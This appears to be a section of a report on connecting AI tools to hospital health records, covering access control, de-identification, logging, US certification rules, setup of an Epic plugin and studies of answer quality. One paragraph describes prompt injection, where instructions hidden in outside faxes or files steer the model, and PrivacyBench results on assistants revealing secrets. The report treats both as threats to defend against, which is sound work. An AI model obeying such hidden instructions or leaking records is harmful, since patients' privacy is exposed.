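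Relying on the model to withhold information is a poor substitute for a permission check. *PrivacyBench* (2025) tested personal assistants that had access to users' secrets. The search step retrieved documents containing secrets 62.8% of the time, and the assistants revealed a secret in 15.8% of conversations designed to draw one out. GPT-5-Nano averaged 6.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 26.6% when asked directly. Even a 6.3% rate would be unacceptable for a hospital, which can avoid the risk by not retrieving passages the user isn't permitted to see.

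For structured data such as laboratory results, *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) also recommends checking permission outside the language model, before the query runs and before the system offers the user a list of possible matches. If a clerk types "Maria Garcia" and the system shows five matching patients before checking permission, the list has already revealed who is a patient.

Permission checks depend on accurate labels. Liu and colleagues cite defences that became vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong. A hospital would have this problem if a doctor copied details from a methadone clinic's letter into an ordinary progress note. Using AI to guess what a user should see is not an easy solution, since one such filter did worse than a simple fixed rule.

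Permission checks also miss employees who open charts out of curiosity. Hospitals often let clinicians open most charts in case of an emergency, so a nurse who looks up a neighbour may pass every check. The hospital has to catch this afterwards by reviewing its access records.

### Searching one patient at a time

A wrong identifier, a faulty match between institutions or text left over from an earlier question can put another patient's information into an answer. The high rates of mixing in the experiments on shared search came from business and simulated data with no check in place. They show that information mixes easily when nothing prevents it, but they don't measure how often a hospital's own system would confuse two patients.

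The simplest protection is for the software to take the patient's identifier from the open chart and add it to every search, instead of letting the model infer the patient from the question. The software should also start a new conversation when the user opens another chart, because Arceo and Narsing warn that long conversations can carry information forward without a fresh permission check. Scout avoided this problem because it kept no memory between tasks.

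Before launch, a hospital can add a few invented patients to a test copy of the system, each with an unmistakable detail, and then ask the system about other patients. If an invented detail appears in any answer, the system has failed to keep patients' information separate.

Limiting the search to one patient also limits the damage from prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document acts as an instruction to the model. An earlier review by Guan and colleagues lists prompt injection among the threats to healthcare chatbots. A chart can contain faxes and files from outside the hospital, so the model may read text written by outsiders. If the system can reach only one chart and can't send messages, a hidden instruction may make an answer wrong but can't collect other patients' records.

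This rule can't apply to a search for similar patients, which has to read other people's charts. Protecting those people's privacy depends mainly on removing identifying details from the charts.

### Removing identities from notes

De-identification software looks for names, dates, telephone numbers and other identifiers. Its recall is the share of identifiers it finds. Even software with 99% recall can leave patients exposed, because a note can contain many identifiers and missing one may be enough to expose the patient.

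Suppose each note contains 20 identifiers and the software has an independent 99% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds all 20 is $0.99^{20} = 0.818$, so about 18% of notes keep at least one identifier. In a collection of 100,000 notes, that is about 18,000.

| Recall | Notes that keep at least one identifier |
|---|---|
| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.5% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Software that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again in the same note, so misses tend to cluster in fewer notes than they would if errors were independent. Those notes most need checking. Recall also weights every identifier equally, although a missed surname matters far more than a missed ward telephone number.

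Philter, a tool developed at UCSF, found 99.46% of identifiers in a 2020 test on UCSF's own notes. At that rate, a note with 20 identifiers would have about a one in ten chance of keeping at least one. Newer tools based on language models may do better, but a hospital should measure recall on its own notes, since local names and abbreviations differ.

Someone may recognise a patient even after the software has removed every identifier. In 2013 the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney compared newspaper stories about accidents and illnesses with hospital data that Washington State sold without names, and identified the patient in 35 of 81 cases. Those data included postcodes and did not meet HIPAA's de-identification standard. In an earlier test for the US government, researchers tried to identify about 15,000 patients whose records met that standard, and succeeded with only two.

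The contrast suggests that careful de-identification of tables works well against this kind of matching. Free-text notes are riskier because they describe events in a patient's life, as with the bakery owner who fell before the mayor's funeral. Both tests predate AI systems that can quickly compare such details with public sources, so they may understate today's risk.

De-identification can also make retrieval worse. Liu and colleagues cite work in which anonymising text reduced recall, the share of relevant passages that the search found, by up to 35%.

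### Logs and local models

Logs can undo the other protections. A nurse who can't open a chart may still be able to read information from it in a log of someone else's questions, and a vendor's engineer may see that information while fixing a fault. A hospital should restrict access to its logs at least as tightly as access to the charts.

The hospital needs records to catch snooping and trace errors, so it shouldn't delete everything at once. It can keep a long-term record of who asked about which patient and when, and delete the full text of prompts and answers much sooner. It can also log a reference to each retrieved passage instead of another copy. The contract with a vendor should specify how long the vendor keeps its own logs.

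Running the models on the hospital's own computers prevents the model's vendor from seeing the data in normal use. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes systems that keep the question, the documents and the intermediate results on the local device. This works only if every step runs locally, including computing the embeddings.

A local model doesn't stop employees from misusing their access, and it can copy retrieved text just as a commercial one can. The hospital also has to secure and update the system itself. A large hospital with good security staff may do this well, but a small one could be less safe than with a competent vendor.

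### Why differential privacy rarely suits a patient's own chart

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what a system reveals. A randomised method $M$ satisfies it if, for any two collections $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of possible outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At 0, the person's record makes no difference to the output. At 0.1, including the record can make an output at most about 1.1 times as likely. The limit rises to about 2.7 times at 1 and about 22,000 times at 10, where the guarantee is weak. Developers usually meet the condition by adding random noise, and each further question uses up more of a fixed privacy budget.

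This works well for questions about large groups. If a doctor asks how many of 4,000 patients on a drug had a serious bleed, an error of two or three hardly matters, and it hides whether any particular patient was among them.

An answer about one patient's chart has to depend on that patient's record. If her potassium is 6.1, the system must report 6.1. Differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ would require the system to be almost as likely to give that answer if the result were not in her record, so the noise that hides the result from an attacker would also hide it from her doctor.

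Privacy protections can make these systems less useful. In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan and colleagues added noise to the word choices of Med42-v2-8B, a small medical model. The share of answers with a leak fell from 85.5% to 31.3%, but the usefulness score also fell, from 3.87 to 3.03 out of 5. Liu and colleagues describe a system that keeps $\varepsilon$ near 10 over hundreds of queries by permanently withdrawing a document from the search once its privacy budget runs out. If the system searched a patient's chart, it could withdraw the note that records a penicillin allergy.

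### Laboratory attacks and real leaks

The experiments measure the success rate of attempted attacks, so they don't measure how common such attempts are. The closest documented case involved an AI note-taker rather than a retrieval system, and nobody attacked it. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the note-taker joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital on 23 September 2024 through the calendar of a doctor who had left fifteen months earlier but was still on the invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

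Larger leaks of health data have also come through ordinary weaknesses. The 2024 breach at Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims, affected about 190 million people. The attackers used stolen login details to enter a system that lacked multi-factor authentication. GuardDog obtained patients' records just by falsely claiming that they were needed for treatment.

More AI tools could now leak patient information. Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*, reports a survey in which nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations said they at least sometimes deploy AI tools or agents without that approval. Imprivata, which commissioned the survey of 250 US healthcare leaders, sells access-control software, so it benefits from alarm about unapproved tools. But Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, also describes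 unauthorised agents as a growing threat to personal information in hospitals.

The lack of a known extraction attack on a hospital's charts is only mildly reassuring. Few hospitals had record-connected systems before 2025, and most users were staff who had no need to attack them. An attack could also be hard to notice, because the logs would show a valid login and a series of questions. The risk will grow if hospitals open shared indexes to patients or to many outside organisations.

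For a staff tool that reads one chart at a time, a hospital should deal with the ordinary weaknesses first: close accounts on the day people leave, require multi-factor authentication and find out which AI tools its staff already use. Removing the former doctor from the invitation would have prevented the Ontario leak, whereas encrypting embeddings would have made no difference.

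## Approving and configuring the connection inside a hospital

Before clinicians can search charts with AI, a US hospital typically needs agreement from several groups of its staff, and getting that agreement takes longer than setting up the software. Stanford took 29 months to go from a first sandbox to a system-wide release, and Duke took ten months to go from the start of its trial to opening Scout across the health system. Hospitals will soon have to do more of the checking themselves, because from 28 December 2026 the US government will no longer require makers of certified EHR software to disclose how they built and tested their predictive tools.

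### Who has to agree

Suppose a cardiology department asks for a tool that can search its patients' charts. Committees have different names in different hospitals, and small hospitals combine several of them, but the request usually passes through these hands:

| Who reviews it | What they need to see | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical sponsor, a senior clinician who answers for the tool | The task, the users and a measure of success | No agreed problem to solve, or a sponsor who leaves |
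| Privacy office | Every place chart text goes, and the legal purpose of each use | A vendor that can't name the company computing its embeddings |
| Security team | Sign-in method, encryption and an outside audit report | An audit that covers the vendor's main service but not the new feature |
| Quality office or ethics board | How staff will evaluate the tool, and whether they will publish the results | A quality project that turns into research partway through |
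| AI committee | Accuracy on local charts, effects on different groups of patients, and a monitoring plan | No clinicians with time to write test questions and mark the answers |
| Procurement and legal staff | Price, business associate agreement (BAA) and liability | A dispute over the vendor's rights to prompts and logs |

The sponsor should choose the measure of success before a pilot starts. For the cardiologists, it might be the minutes they spend finding a patient's last heart scan. Without a measure, the AI committee can judge the pilot only by how much clinicians like it.

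Security teams have no settled federal checklist, and the delayed HIPAA Security Rule would leave some questions open even if HHS adopted it as proposed. The EHR Association, a trade group of record-software companies, points out in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal would require encryption consistent with "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. A hospital therefore has to choose a standard itself and write it into the contract.

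Before collecting any data, teams can ask the ethics board for a written decision on whether the project is research, to avoid trouble with the board later. Duke treated its trial of Scout as research from the start and began the formal security review only after the trial had ended. Duke therefore had evidence from real use before the review, but a serious security finding could have forced it to change the tool it had just tested.

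*Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes how Stanford's data science team reviews AI tools. The process includes an ethics review, a simulation of how useful the tool would be, a financial projection and a check on whether the IT department could support it. Of the six tools the team assessed, two had moved on to planning and implementation. The assessments predate ChatEHR, but the simulation step would suit it because the usefulness of its answers depends on whether staff have time to act on them.

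Published timelines come mostly from large academic centres that wrote their own software, and a hospital that buys a product may move faster. Staff may also bypass the approval process. Slow reviews could explain why so many organisations in the Imprivata survey deployed AI tools without formal IT approval, but so could the lack of any review process.

### Setting up OpenAI's Epic connection

OpenAI publishes setup instructions for its Epic plugin, which works in both ChatGPT and Codex, its agent for coding and other tasks. The hospital's Epic team and the administrator of its ChatGPT workspace share the work:

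1. **Request the app.** OpenAI gives the hospital two client IDs, one for a test copy of Epic and one for the live system. The Epic team uses the test ID to request OpenAI's app, OpenAI approves the request, and the team enables the app and confirms which kinds of FHIR data it may read.
2. **Create a test plugin.** The workspace administrator enters the web address of the test system, gives the plugin a name such as "Epic Staging" and publishes it to chosen roles.
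3. **Test it.** Test users sign in with Epic test accounts and try the connection on synthetic records.
4. **Connect the live system.** Both teams repeat the steps with the live ID and address, and give the new plugin a different name so that nobody confuses the two.
5. **Restrict the roles.** The administrator decides which roles can use the live plugin. The general "Workspace role" covers only people without a custom role, so a hospital that has created a "cardiology" role must add it separately.
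6. **Sign in.** Each clinician connects their own Epic account.

A clinician therefore needs both a workspace role that allows them to use the plugin and an Epic account that allows them to open the chart. The connection is also read-only, so a wrong answer can lead to a changed prescription or a message to a patient only if a person acts on it.

Read-only access may not remain the norm. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), from the HHS office that certifies health-record software (ONC), lists moving "beyond read-only interactions" among the office's priorities for future FHIR connections. A hospital should require separate approval for write access, even if the vendor presents it as an update.

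During setup, the administrator may see a healthcare warning. OpenAI states that accepting it does not create or extend a business associate agreement (BAA), and that enabling a plugin doesn't mean the agreement covers every product. If a hospital's agreement covers ChatGPT but not Codex, a doctor might still find the same plugin in both, and only the hospital's settings and training would keep patient data out of Codex.

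The procedure controls access fairly well, but the hospital has to check the quality of the answers itself. Synthetic records can show that the connection works and that a restricted chart stays inaccessible. They are usually tidier than real charts, so they are a weak test of whether the system can find a result in a scanned letter or detect a conflict between two medicine lists. The hospital needs a second test on real charts, with clinicians who know what the answers should be.

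The data types the Epic team approves also affect what the system can miss. If the team approves laboratory results but not clinical notes, the plugin can report a potassium level but not the doctor's reason for stopping a drug. Clinicians should therefore help choose the data types.

OpenAI's example questions identify the patient by record number or full name. Patients can share a full name, so staff should use the record number or, where the hospital has set this up, open ChatGPT from inside the chart. In either case, they should check the patient's birth date before relying on the answer.

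### What changes when the hospital builds the tool

Scout required more work from Duke but gave it more control. Duke could shorten the search window when costs were too high and use its own logs to trace a defect.

A hospital that uses OpenAI's connection can train its users and restrict access as tightly as Duke does. But it depends on OpenAI to change how the model searches and writes, and it can trace a defect only if it can get detailed enough logs. Duke has to find and fix Scout's defects itself, which takes engineers that most hospitals don't have.

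### Contract terms to settle first

The law requires some of these terms in a BAA, but a hospital usually has to negotiate the details.

| Term | What the hospital should ask for |
|---|---|
| Training on data | No use of prompts, chart text, answers or feedback to train or improve models, and no de-identifying them for that purpose without written permission |
| Retention | A fixed number of days for each kind of copy, including caches and logs |
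| Subcontractors | A list of names, notice before the list changes, and a right to object |
| Audit | Yearly outside security reports, and logs detailed enough to trace a single answer |
| Deletion | Removal from indexes and backups by a stated date, with written confirmation |
| Breach notice | A deadline of a few days |
| Model changes | Notice before the vendor replaces the model, and time to test the new one |

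When a clinician marks an answer as bad, the vendor may receive the whole conversation, including the patient's details.

The deadline for breach notice matters because HIPAA allows a vendor up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the hospital, which then has up to 60 days to tell patients. If the vendor legally counts as the hospital's agent, however, the hospital's 60 days start when the vendor discovers the breach, and a slow vendor could use up all of them.

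A court order can override a vendor's promise to delete data. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that consumers had deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, but it shows why a hospital should prefer a vendor that stores little data. The contract should also require the vendor to tell the hospital if a court order prevents deletion.

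### What HTI-5 removes

Hospitals will also need contracts to get information that federal rules have until now required some vendors to provide. ONC's HTI-5 final rule reduces what software must do to earn federal certification, which hospitals rely on to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule cuts 14 criteria and revises seven.

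Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association, lists among these attributes the tool's funding source, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks.

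HTI-5 removes the source attributes, the risk-management duty and the requirement to keep both up to date, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. GAO confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the duties formally last until then.

#### Did the duty cover generative AI?

ONC's definition of a predictive tool probably covered large language models in some cases. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers technology that supports decisions by deriving relationships from training data and producing a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". A language model that analyses a chart to help a doctor choose a treatment fits this definition. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability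 Focuses on AI*, a legal commentary, concluded that large language models would likely count if a certified developer supplied them and clinicians used them to support decisions.

The condition about the supplier excludes many record-connected systems. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) explains that certified developers who supply no decision-support tools have no source attributes to fill in. The duty therefore probably applied to an AI feature Epic supplied for clinical decisions, but not to OpenAI's plugin or the tools Stanford and Duke built.

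*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to hospital AI governance, instead treats a hospital that builds its own predictive tool as a developer that must provide all 31 attributes itself. ONC's explanation is more authoritative, because the attribute requirements are conditions for certifying a developer's software. HTI-5 therefore takes little away from a hospital that connects an outside AI product to its records, and matters more for the alerts, risk scores and AI features that come with the EHR software.

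#### The government's reasons and the objection to them

ONC gave its reasons for the proposed change in the Federal Register (2025). It had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute, or that the disclosures had improved care. It had once estimated that the disclosures could save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to better sepsis models, but it no longer believed that hospitals were getting this benefit. Certified developers had also complained of a burden that other technology companies didn't face. The proposal also cited an executive order on removing barriers to AI.

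The evidence that nobody used the disclosures is thin. ONC was writing less than a year after they became available, and much of its information came from the companies that had to produce them. A year earlier, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had encouraged clinicians to tell hospital leaders and developers, "show me the source attributes!"

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule, accepts that few clinicians read the disclosures at the bedside, but argues that they were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor AI tools. Those staff now have to ask each vendor for the same information. The hospital governance guide supports the essay's argument, since its intake checklist requires the disclosures for every clinical AI tool. The essay also reports that a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal.

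The objection is sound, because a committee can benefit from a document that a busy doctor never opens. It would be stronger with an example of a hospital that rejected a bad tool after reading its attributes. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* calls the requirements narrow, but also "some of the only existing federal transparency guardrails for healthcare AI". Without them, the remaining safeguards would mainly be the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices, which doesn't cover many decision-support tools, and a federal rule against discrimination in patient care.

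Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes by name. Nonalgorithmic recommends making them a term of the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. For a record-connected system, the hospital should also ask questions the old list wasn't designed to cover, such as which parts of the chart the system searches, how often it misses a relevant passage, and what it shows the user when a source is unavailable.

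### Watching the system after launch

A hospital has to keep testing a tool after approving it, because the vendor may replace the model, the Epic team may change which data the tool can read, and clinicians may start using it for tasks that nobody reviewed. The hospital can rerun a fixed set of questions with known answers after every change. It should also have clinicians check a random sample of the tool's answers in routine use against the patients' charts.

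Small samples can be falsely reassuring. If a share $p$ of answers contains a serious error, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of $n$ answers is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of answers contain an error, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance. At five minutes per answer, checking 300 takes 25 hours. Looking for omissions takes longer because the reviewer has to read the chart, not just the cited passages. A hospital can reduce the work by concentrating on answers that could lead to harm, such as those about allergies or blood thinners.

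Managers should give staff an easy way to report a bad answer, and someone needs the authority to switch the tool off at night or at a weekend. The privacy office should review who searched for whom, which requires the EHR's own access records. ONC had proposed dropping the certification requirements for audit logs, access control and multi-factor authentication, but it scaled back its plans (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). According to Pennic, the final rule preserved foundational privacy and security requirements. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of the adjustments, including some of ONC's decisions not to go ahead with proposals.

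Records of human review can expose problems that don't show up in a vendor's accuracy figures. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the reviewers overturned more than half of the AI's non-approvals. Searching charts is a different task, but a hospital can similarly record how often clinicians correct an answer, and why.

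### What patients hear, and whether they can refuse

HIPAA requires a hospital to give patients a notice of its privacy practices, but the notice doesn't have to mention AI. Patients can ask the hospital to restrict how it uses their records for treatment, but the hospital can generally refuse. So American patients usually have no right to keep their charts out of a tool the hospital uses for care.

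Some states require more openness. Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when their care involves AI. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Neither law lets a patient stop a doctor from searching the chart with AI. In Europe, a hospital has to explain how it uses personal data and consider a patient's objection where the right to object applies.

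Surveys suggest that most patients want to know when AI is used in their care. *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt et al., 2024) found that about 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that being notified was important to them. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) found that about 66% of respondents had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them.

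These surveys covered AI in general, and people may feel differently about software that finds an old scan for their own doctor. They also date from 2023, before hospitals had opened record-connected systems widely. Attitudes may also depend on the task. In a 2024 UK survey by the Health Foundation, an independent charity, 54% of the public supported using AI in patient care and 61% supported using it for administration.

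An experiment at Duke suggests that telling patients about AI use lowers their satisfaction only slightly, at least for messages, although hospitals may worry that it will put them off. Cavalier and colleagues (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 2025) showed patients replies to medical questions and varied the stated author. Saying that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and more than three-quarters of patients were satisfied either way.

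A hospital could reasonably tell patients that its staff use AI to search their charts, which company handles the data, and whether that company can train models on it. It could also let patients opt out by blocking the tool from their charts. Their doctors would then have to search by hand and might miss something the tool would have found, so the hospital should explain this when it offers the choice.

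### Hospitals without review staff

A small rural hospital may have one person handling privacy, security and compliance, and no data scientist. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) examined a 2023 survey of US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to do these checks. The survey predates most generative tools, which are harder to evaluate because a reviewer has to read each answer.

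Losing the source attributes could affect small hospitals most. The disclosures came with the software, and a large hospital is better placed to demand them in a contract. However, a hospital with nobody to read the disclosures gained little from them. They would have been more useful if a state hospital association or a group of small hospitals had reviewed them once for all its members.

Health organisations want HHS to support AI governance and help with evaluating tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). Some small hospitals already use Epic software hosted by a larger health system, and they could rely on that system's security review and contract. They would still need to test the tool on their own charts, because the larger system's results may not hold for a hospital that receives most of its outside records by fax.

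A small hospital working alone can start with a read-only tool that a few clinicians use for one patient at a time. It needs a signed BAA that covers the exact product, a few dozen test questions drawn from its own charts, and a named person who can turn the tool off. If it can't spare anyone to check the answers each month, it would do better to wait until it can share that work with another hospital.

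## What access to the record changes for the individual patient

Suppose an 82-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and his doctor wants to start him on apixaban, a drug that prevents clots. The patient is invented, but the dosing rule is real. The US label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, sets the usual dose at 5 mg twice daily and halves it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions. Counting each true condition as 1 and each false one as 0, the lower dose applies when

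$$[\text{age} \ge 80] + [\text{weight} \le 60\text{ kg}] + [\text{creatinine} \ge 1.5\text{ mg/dL}] \ \ge\ 2$$

Hospital A has the man's age and a creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, of 1.3. Only clinic B has recorded his weight, 58 kg.

| What the system can read | What it knows about him | Best possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and the label | Nothing beyond the question | The rule, and a request for all three values |
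| Hospital A's record as well | Age 82, creatinine 1.3 | "The dose depends on his weight, which is not in this record" |
| Both records | Age 82, creatinine 1.3, weight 58 kg | 2.5 mg twice daily, if the weight is current |

If the system reads only hospital A's record and treats the missing weight as normal, it will recommend 5 mg, twice the labelled dose of a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The answer would look tailored to the patient because it would cite his real age and creatinine, but an answer that only stated the dosing rule would be safer.

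Here the doctor could also weigh him, which takes a minute. The connection to clinic B matters more for facts the doctor can't measure during the visit. Suppose clinic B had also prescribed itraconazole, an antifungal drug that raises apixaban levels. Under the label, doctors should halve a 5 mg dose for patients who take both drugs, but avoid the combination in patients already on 2.5 mg. A system that had the itraconazole on record but not the weight would recommend 2.5 mg, when the doctor should look for a different drug.

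Even with both records, the dose could be wrong. If clinic B weighed him two years ago and he now weighs 63 kg, he meets only one condition and should take 5 mg. The lower dose might not protect him enough from a stroke.

Experiments on real charts support part of what this case suggests. Giving the AI access to a patient's chart makes its answers more useful to that patient, and a good search can replace reading much of the chart. There is much less evidence that this access improves patients' health.

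### The same questions with and without a chart

The most direct test is Google's *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,257 health questions from web searches, chatbot-style templates and patients' calls to their care teams, and paired each with a plausible match from 1,945 de-identified US records. Gemini 3.0 Flash then answered each question three times: without a record, with a summary of the patient's demographics, conditions and medicines, and with the full notes. The summaries averaged 269 words and the full notes nearly 13,000.

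Clinicians who could see the full record rated the answers to 95 of the questions on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Clinicians' average rating | No record | Short summary | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful overall | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Gives clear next steps | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Agrees with medical consensus | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The gains in the first two rows are statistically significant, but the differences in the third are not. Using the record made the answers fit the patient better but did not make their medical content more correct, mostly because that content was already good. In one example, a woman whose record showed a persistently fast heartbeat, weight loss and chronic fatigue asked what a fast heartbeat means. The generic answer listed possible causes. The answer generated with her record described the fast heartbeat as persistent and said it might help explain her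 other symptoms.

The raters' knowledge of the record probably widened the gap, since a generic answer looks worse to someone who knows what it left out. That is a reasonable way to judge an answer for a particular person, but it means the 0.13 isn't a general score for chatbots. Ninety-five questions are also too few to detect a rare harm. Sayres and colleagues had an automated rater score all 2,257 questions, and it found small gains in accuracy. But on the questions that clinicians also rated, it scored helpfulness with full notes at 0.95, almost twice the clinicians' score, so its other results are somewhat suspect.

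Clinicians rated answers based on the short summary as highly as those based on the full notes. A patient who types in their age, conditions and medicines may therefore get most of the benefit without connecting their record. This probably depends on the question, and many of the test questions were general, such as whether snoring is unhealthy. When a patient asked about mammogram results that weren't in the record, the model with full notes flagged that they were missing, while the model with the summary fabricated some. The summaries also weren't designed to include weight or creatinine, so they would have been little use for the apixaban dose. The comparison of summaries with full notes is the closest any of these experiments came to testing structured data against notes.

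### Searching the chart or reading more of it

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* describes BRIE, a set of 508 questions a doctor might have when admitting a patient to hospital. The answers come from the notes of 68 adults treated at Stanford, who had a median of 400 notes each. A language model wrote the questions and answers, and physicians checked them. The main measure is fact recall, the share of facts in the checked answer that also appear in the system's answer. The typical answer has five facts, so leaving one out gives a score of 0.8.

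The Stanford researchers tested nine models. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 reading as many recent notes as would fit, scored 0.78, meaning it left out more than a fifth of the facts. The worst scored 0.28. The models invented facts much less often than they omitted them. In a sample of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the facts in their answers.

Models that searched the record using embeddings did as well as or better than models that read the recent notes, and they processed 69% less text. Cheap models gained the most from search, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score rising by 0.18 from 0.43. When the answer depended on information more than 180,000 tokens back in the record, recall fell by 0.16 for models reading recent notes but didn't fall significantly for models using search. For a patient with a cough and breathlessness, search found a 2019 lung test showing severe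 obstruction that models reading the recent notes missed.

No method worked well for questions that drew on several hospital visits. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer about one patient's history of pancreatitis included the episodes in 2020 and May 2022 but left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's enzyme levels had been normal. A doctor reading that answer could think pancreatitis more likely this time than the full history suggests. Letting the model run its own repeated searches did not improve results over a single embedding search, although it did on the Hokkaido platform. The Stanford agent could search only by keyword, which may explain the difference.

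These scores may be somewhat harsh. Many clinical questions have more than one good answer, and recall rose by 0.12 on average when the researchers scored each response against the valid answer it matched best. All facts also count equally, so missing an allergy lowers the score no more than missing an appointment date. Newer models may omit fewer facts.

An earlier study by Myers and colleagues found similar results. They had models list imaging procedures, build timelines of antibiotic use and identify key diagnoses from real hospital records. Models given retrieved text did as well as or better than models given the most recent notes, and nearly as well as models using their full context, with far less text.

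Searching a patient's record can improve answers even when a model could read the whole record. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight models 1,000 questions on 100 patient histories, presented as simulated conversations based on the MIMIC hospital data. The histories averaged about 35,000 tokens, short enough for many models to read whole, but retrieving the most relevant passages generally gave better answers than supplying the full history. Reading only the latest admissions worked worst when the evidence was old.

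They also included 286 questions with a false premise, which the history could not answer. Models that did well on the ordinary questions didn't necessarily recognise these. The doctor in the apixaban case needs a system that does, because the correct response to "What did he weigh at hospital A?" is that hospital A has no record of his weight.

### Predicting what will happen to a patient

*EHR-RAG*, the system that handles numbers separately from text, was built for prediction. Cao and colleagues tested it on EHRSHOT, a public collection of de-identified structured records. They gave GPT-5 four prediction tasks and compared several methods of choosing which parts of the record it read.

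The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over all possible outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 100.

| Task | Most recent events | Plain embedding search | Randomly chosen passages | *EHR-RAG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay of a week or more | 66.5 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 70.2 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 44.4 | 43.4 | 49.6 | 60.9 |
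| New diagnosis of heart attack | 58.0 | 59.8 | 47.2 | 76.3 |
| Severity of anaemia | 28.4 | 20.4 | 32.4 | 44.1 |

*EHR-RAG* beat the best alternative by an average of 10.76 points. Plain embedding search did worse than using the latest events on three of the four tasks, and worse than random passages on two. A passage that resembles the question may be little help in predicting what happens next, and a hospital that adds a standard search to structured records could make its predictions worse.

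Accuracy alone is a poor measure of performance, as the heart attack task shows. Given random passages, GPT-5 identified none of the heart attacks but was still right 89.2% of the time, because most patients didn't have one.

Part of the gain comes from searching twice, once for evidence that the outcome will happen and once for evidence that it won't. Without this step, accuracy on anaemia fell from 57.0% to 46.8%. Cao and colleagues give the example of a 56-year-old woman with diabetes and severe obesity who had just had surgery on a brain aneurysm. The simpler methods predicted a long stay based on her risks. *EHR-RAG* also retrieved signs of her quick recovery and predicted a short stay, and she went home the next day.

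Every method in the comparison had access to the patient's record, so the experiment shows which way of searching works best but not how much the record itself adds. A correct prediction also helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. If the hospital has no nurse to call people at risk of readmission, for example, the predictions won't reduce readmissions.

### From good answers to better health

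Most evidence about commercial systems comes from clinicians' ratings. OpenAI reports that physicians evaluated ChatGPT with connected records across 27 uses, including medication reviews and handoff summaries, and that 99.1% of their 4,363 ratings were "safe", which leaves about 39 that were not. The announcement doesn't compare these answers with answers produced without the record. A safe answer can also be incomplete, and a physician has to know the chart well to notice.

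OpenAI also writes that in tests with records from several institutions, ChatGPT found real contraindications and treatment interactions that clinicians could miss without the full history. The itraconazole example shows how this could happen. To judge the net benefit, one would also need to know how many interactions ChatGPT missed and how many false alarms it raised.

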